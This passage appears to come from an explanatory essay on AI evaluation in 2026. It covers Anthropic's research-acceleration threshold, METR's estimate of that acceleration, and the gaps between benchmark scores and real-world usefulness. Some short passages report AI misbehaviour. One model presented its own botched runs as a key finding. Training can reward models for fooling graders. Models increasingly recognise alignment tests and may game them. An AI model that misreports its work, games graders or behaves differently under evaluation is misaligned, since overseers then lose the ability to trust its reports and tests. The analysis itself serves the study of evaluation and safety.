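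In July 2026 Anthropic also decided that its threshold, which is meant to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, would not be met if AI merely kept the rate of progress steady when it would otherwise have halved. AI would then have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but no acceleration would be visible. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

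### METR's estimate

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let a small METR team examine its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This range reflects the team's judgement and is not a statistical confidence interval.

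The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Ratios on the index depend on such assumptions because its units have no fixed meaning, so it is not precise enough to support a cut-off of exactly 2.

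The policy also requires a judgement about causes. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, for example, AI would have contributed 0.8 of the increase and other factors 0.2. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. On the remaining condition, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

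Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and it is a safety reason if the concern is a race, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

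### Which baseline, and which models?

A ratio can be high because the current rate is fast or because the earlier one was slow. In a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that a slow earlier rate may explain the high ratio. OpenAI's progress on the ordinary Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025, so Anthropic may just have received the same boost later. Nobody had credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of the time were too weak.

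METR's own figures partly support this objection. When it included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The objection explains current progress less well. A late boost from reasoning could explain why progress sped up in 2025, but METR also saw internal evidence, which readers can't see, about why it was still fast a year later.

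The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph using only Anthropic's largest models at each point. The data then fitted a one-time jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at about 1.6 times the earlier rate. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to benefit from the first Mythos model gave 1.7 times. dprkay still thinks the current rate is about double, but suspects it was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

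Epoch AI dealt with this problem in its study of acceleration by preparing the data in four ways. For example, one version used only models that set a new record, and another used the main numbered releases from three developers. Anthropic's policy specifies neither the index nor the models to include, so people who accept its wording can reach different ratios in good faith.

METR's baseline also differs slightly from the policy's, because METR used the trend over a fixed period, while the policy calls for the fastest rate sustained over an extended period without significant help from AI. On dprkay's reading of the graph, AECI is now rising by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic had once sustained 20 points a year without AI's help, the ratio would be under 1.5. But AI was already helping somewhat by 2025, and if that help raised the earlier rate,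 the true acceleration would be greater than METR's figure.

### Has Anthropic crossed it?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that research had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Although 1.97 is below 2, "about 2" would have been more informative to readers than "less than 2".

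On November 2, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on November 5, and Cotra, who had no part in it, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. On November 10, it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met.

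In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) explains how both statements can be true. The policy allows the company to act on what it expects, and Anthropic based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. This is a sensible way to write a safety threshold because benchmark scores show how fast research was going some time ago, so a company that waits for them will act late. Anthropic has admitted that it once noticed an acceleration only after it had happened.

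But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. The company's forecasts were also among the material METR could not describe. The public therefore knows that Anthropic considers the threshold met, and has good evidence that progress has sped up a lot, but can't tell whether the speed-up is more than double or how much of it AI caused.

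### Fixed commitments or judgement?

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, was much closer to a fixed commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if a model was about to reach the next level before adequate protections were ready. Such a promise is useful because the company makes it before it knows what it would have to give up to keep it. A firm with a finished model, impatient customers and a rival about to release has a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous result favourably. Outsiders can also check whether a company has followed a fixed rule. Company frameworks of this kind have since served as a foundation for laws in the EU, California and New York.

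Anthropic gives two main reasons for moving away from fixed rules. The first is that tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or turn out too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The uplift cut-off that no model could have reached illustrates this well. The second is that if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections could end up setting the pace of development. Better tests would not remove this second reason, because it is about competition.

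Relying on judgement makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer is correcting a threshold or backing away from it. Anthropic revised the research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, four months before announcing that it had met the threshold. The July change has a reasonable explanation, and the company still declared the threshold met. But a less scrupulous developer could use the same freedom to move a threshold whenever a model came close to it.

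Most of the people who use this freedom work for the AI company itself. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on it. These two also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members elect most of the board. At OpenAI, under the 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Candidates in a medical exam, by contrast, don't set the pass mark or grade their own papers. The EU's computation threshold is closest to this, because lawmakers set it and the Commission can revise it.

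Outside review can make up for some of this. Anthropic's policy requires it when a risk report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They see a nearly complete version of the report and can publish their disagreements, but they can't block a release.

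A company could also keep judging the evidence itself but set rules in advance for unclear cases. It might apply safeguards to any model within a stated distance of the threshold until an outside reviewer agrees that the model is below it. Anthropic voluntarily did something like this with Claude Opus 4. Its obligations are looser for the research threshold. If a model meets that threshold, Anthropic is committed to ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, systematic alignment tests and published reports. It promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

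## Do scores predict what happens in use?

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict an outcome outside the test, such as how well university applicants later do as students. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other tasks, people and settings. AI developers rely on both whenever they act on a score, as Anthropic did when it treated written bioweapon plans as evidence about real attacks.

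### The steps from a score to the world

Suppose a company reads that a coding model solves 80% of the repairs in a benchmark, and concludes that buying the model will improve its products. That conclusion takes four steps, and each needs its own evidence:

| Step | How it could fail | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From the items to the domain | The model remembers the benchmark's repairs | Results on new repairs of the same kind |
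| From the domain to real work | The code works, but nobody could maintain it | Trials on jobs that people needed done, judged by those who would use the result |
| From the model's work to the work of people using it | Staff lose more time checking the code than they save | Randomised comparisons of people with and without the model |
| From people's work to benefit or harm | The company finishes features sooner, but customers don't want them | Records of outcomes such as sales, illnesses or attacks |

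Researchers can test whether a score holds for the wider domain by writing new questions, as they did to check GSM8K. Testing the later steps requires more expensive studies. Results at those steps can also be better than the score suggests, since a person may catch a model's mistakes or find a use for it that the benchmark didn't cover.

### Code that passes its tests

Most coding benchmarks use automated grading, in which a program runs tests on the model's code. In holistic grading, a person judges whether the work as a whole is good enough to use. METR compared the two in August 2025 on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to add to the project. Typical faults were missing tests or documentation and poor code quality. METR estimated that a person would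 need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a passing attempt.

That was a small sample and an old model, but a later comparison also found a large gap. METR's *Notes* report that in March 2026, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. If that share held for a model that scored 80%, maintainers would accept only about 40% of its repairs. METR limits the finding to agents that work without further elicitation or human feedback. The agents might do better if they could revise a first attempt after a reviewer's comments, as a new employee usually can.

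Code that needs fixing can still save time. Suppose a job takes 80 minutes by hand, checking the agent's attempt takes 10, and fixing a usable attempt takes 25. If 38% of attempts are usable and people redo the rest by hand, the average job takes:

10 + 0.38 × 25 + 0.62 × 80 ≈ 69 minutes

The agent saves 11 minutes. But if checking takes longer than about 21 minutes, people would finish sooner without the agent, even though its test score is the same.

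### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Most office work has no automatic tests, so someone has to judge the result. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and scored the output with a rubric of what they would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average.

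Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision. Hong and colleagues also warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the job, because they may have met the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A mistake like that can make a report worthless, no matter how many other rubric items the report meets.

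*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks in November. None of the six met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch, a small research organisation, chose the tasks and set the standard itself, so another employer might accept lower-quality work. Its average score can also understate progress over time. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If nine remaining tasks average 65% and the dropped task would have scored 100%, removing it lowers the same model's average from 68.5% to 65%.

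### METR's judgement tasks

METR faced the same problem when it tried to measure how far AI could automate AI research, because that research involves many decisions that no program can grade. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in one of its five tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

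According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at rating arguments. The article also reports that METR placed newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings about evaluation design are compatible if a design can be competent without being one METR would want to use. They suggest real progress, but a scale with only a few levels of expert approval can't show how fast it is. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

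METR's tests of individual models show a similar contrast. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) later called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic had a chance to edit the summary containing these judgments before METR approved the final text.

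### Training on tasks that a program can grade

Part of the contrast may come from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to high scores. This works best when scoring takes little time and effort, as it does for code and mathematics. It may take years to learn whether a choice of research direction was right, so models get much less practice at making such choices.

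Benchmark designers prefer gradable tasks for the same practical reasons. As a result, a score can overstate a model's wider ability even if the model has never seen the questions. Suppose a 20-point gain on a coding benchmark used to go with a 20-point gain on ordinary software work. A developer then trains a model intensively on gradable coding tasks, and its score rises by 20 points. If 8 of those points come from better general skills and 12 from skills that help only with tasks of that kind, ordinary work improves by only 8 points. Training can also reward a model for satisfying the grader without doing the job, for instance by finding the expected answers.

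It is unclear how much of the practice carries over to other work. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML may have shown no acceleration because models take it without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The question of carryover also affects METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed because, as Lorica points out, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

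### When people use the model

In an uplift trial, researchers usually decide at random which people have access to AI, or which tasks they may use it for. With enough people or tasks, the two groups should be similar in everything except access to AI, so a large difference in results is probably due to AI.

A model's own score can be a very poor substitute for such a trial. Andrew Bean and colleagues had 1,298 people in the UK work through medical scenarios, some using one of three language models and a control group using whatever sources they liked. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. Neither medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted this. The models were from 2024, but the result shows that people can do much worse with a model than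 the model does alone when they don't know what to tell it or which of its suggestions to trust.

In early 2025, METR tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced software developers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

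The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because AI tools have become much better and the developers knew their projects unusually well. The gap between their impressions and their measured times is still a good reason for caution about surveys. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that effect.

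### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Some posts presented the 18% as a proven productivity gain, but *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) rejects that reading.

In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider the new data unreliable. Many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably affected who took part. And it could not reliably measure how long developers spent on a task when they ran several AI agents at once.

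The refusals probably made AI look less helpful than it was. Suppose developers have ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the others. If the developers submit only the tasks they wouldn't mind doing by hand, the trial may include just the five where AI doesn't help. The trial would then show no effect, although AI would have cut the total time for all ten tasks by a quarter.

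One solution is to let everyone use AI but give people different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

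This is good evidence that a better model can help people more on a task of this kind. The pilot can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it, because nobody worked without it. It also used only one task, whose result is easy to measure in seconds of running time. A 1.8-fold speed-up doesn't mean the final program was 1.8 times as good, since the last few hours may have brought only small improvements.

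### From faster work to more valuable work

The benefit to an employer also depends on how much of the job the AI speeds up. If a share f of the working time becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If programming takes up 40% of a job and becomes 1.8 times as fast, the whole job becomes about 1.22 times as fast. Even instant programming would make the job only 1.67 times as fast, unless people changed how they spent the rest of their time.

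People do change what they work on, and this makes uplift harder to define. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work. A worker could truthfully report any of the three. Say an analyst used to spend a whole day on a report. With AI, the report takes half a day, and the analyst spends the other half making charts that would have taken five days without AI. Uplift is 2 times on the old task and 10 times on the new one. But if the charts are worth only a fifth as much as the report, the day's work is worth 1.2 times as much as before.

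### Novices in a biology laboratory

The same gap between knowledge and results matters for dangerous work. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices. They attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

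| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with language models did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The uncertainty interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit.

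The trial found no large effect, but it couldn't rule out a worrying one. Only four people in one group and five in the other completed the workflow, so the data are compatible with AI raising the completion rate by about 6 percentage points, which would nearly double it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones could have a larger effect.

Studies of written and computer-based work have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, on eight sets of biosecurity problems, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. In Anthropic's planning trial, the uplift was 2.53 times. The tasks and participants differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But together they suggest that people lose some of the advantage a model gives them when they have to handle equipment,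 notice that an experiment has gone wrong and repeat it.

Even a large laboratory effect would not be enough to show how much AI raises the risk of an attack, because that also depends on how many people want to attempt one, whether they can get materials, and whether the authorities would catch them.

### Evidence that scores do track usefulness

These gaps don't make scores useless. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the best models in Epoch's October trial, were also at or near the top of its capability index. The pilot with two Claude models suggests that people get more help from a newer model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports a similar improvement inside the company, where its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

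Progress on benchmarks has therefore come with progress on real work, but a score is a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks from the company's employees than on the more verifiable tasks in METR's original set, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

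Scores are also less informative when someone is choosing among the best models. If scores correlate with usefulness at r across all models, the expected correlation within a narrower group is:

r(narrow) = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here u is the spread of scores in the narrower group divided by the spread among all models. The formula assumes that the relationship between scores and usefulness is the same throughout the range. If r is 0.8 and the leading models' scores vary a quarter as much as all models' scores, the correlation among the leaders is about 0.32. A benchmark could reliably distinguish a 2023 model from a 2026 one and still be little help to a company choosing between two models released in the same month. The company would learn more from trying both on a sample of its own work.

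### A plausible conclusion with weak evidence

Developers can't check every prediction in that way. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Nobody can run a trial of that outcome, so Anthropic based its argument on claims about the models and its safeguards. One claim was that the models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that broadly affected their behaviour without the company noticing.

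Anthropic gave four arguments for this claim. They drew on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it had trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each argument alone supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could support "very unlikely" only if they were largely independent. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 50% at first and each argument cuts the odds to a third. Four independent arguments would reduce the chance to about 1%. If all four relied on the same kind of test and shared its flaws, they might reduce it only to 25%, the same as a single argument would.

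Different evaluations could realistically share a flaw. A November 2026 study of 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations, summarised by METR, found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often notice that an environment looks fake or that a task is a trap. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to know whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Cotra thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

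Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight", since it used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version.

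The reviewers were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how strongly its verdict supports the conclusion that the risk is low. Suppose the chance that the risk was high was 10% before the report. If the methods would lead to a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, that verdict reduces the chance only to about 8.6%. The conclusion would probably be right, but mainly because the risk was already likely to be low. The reviewers accepted it because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that becomes weaker as models become more capable.
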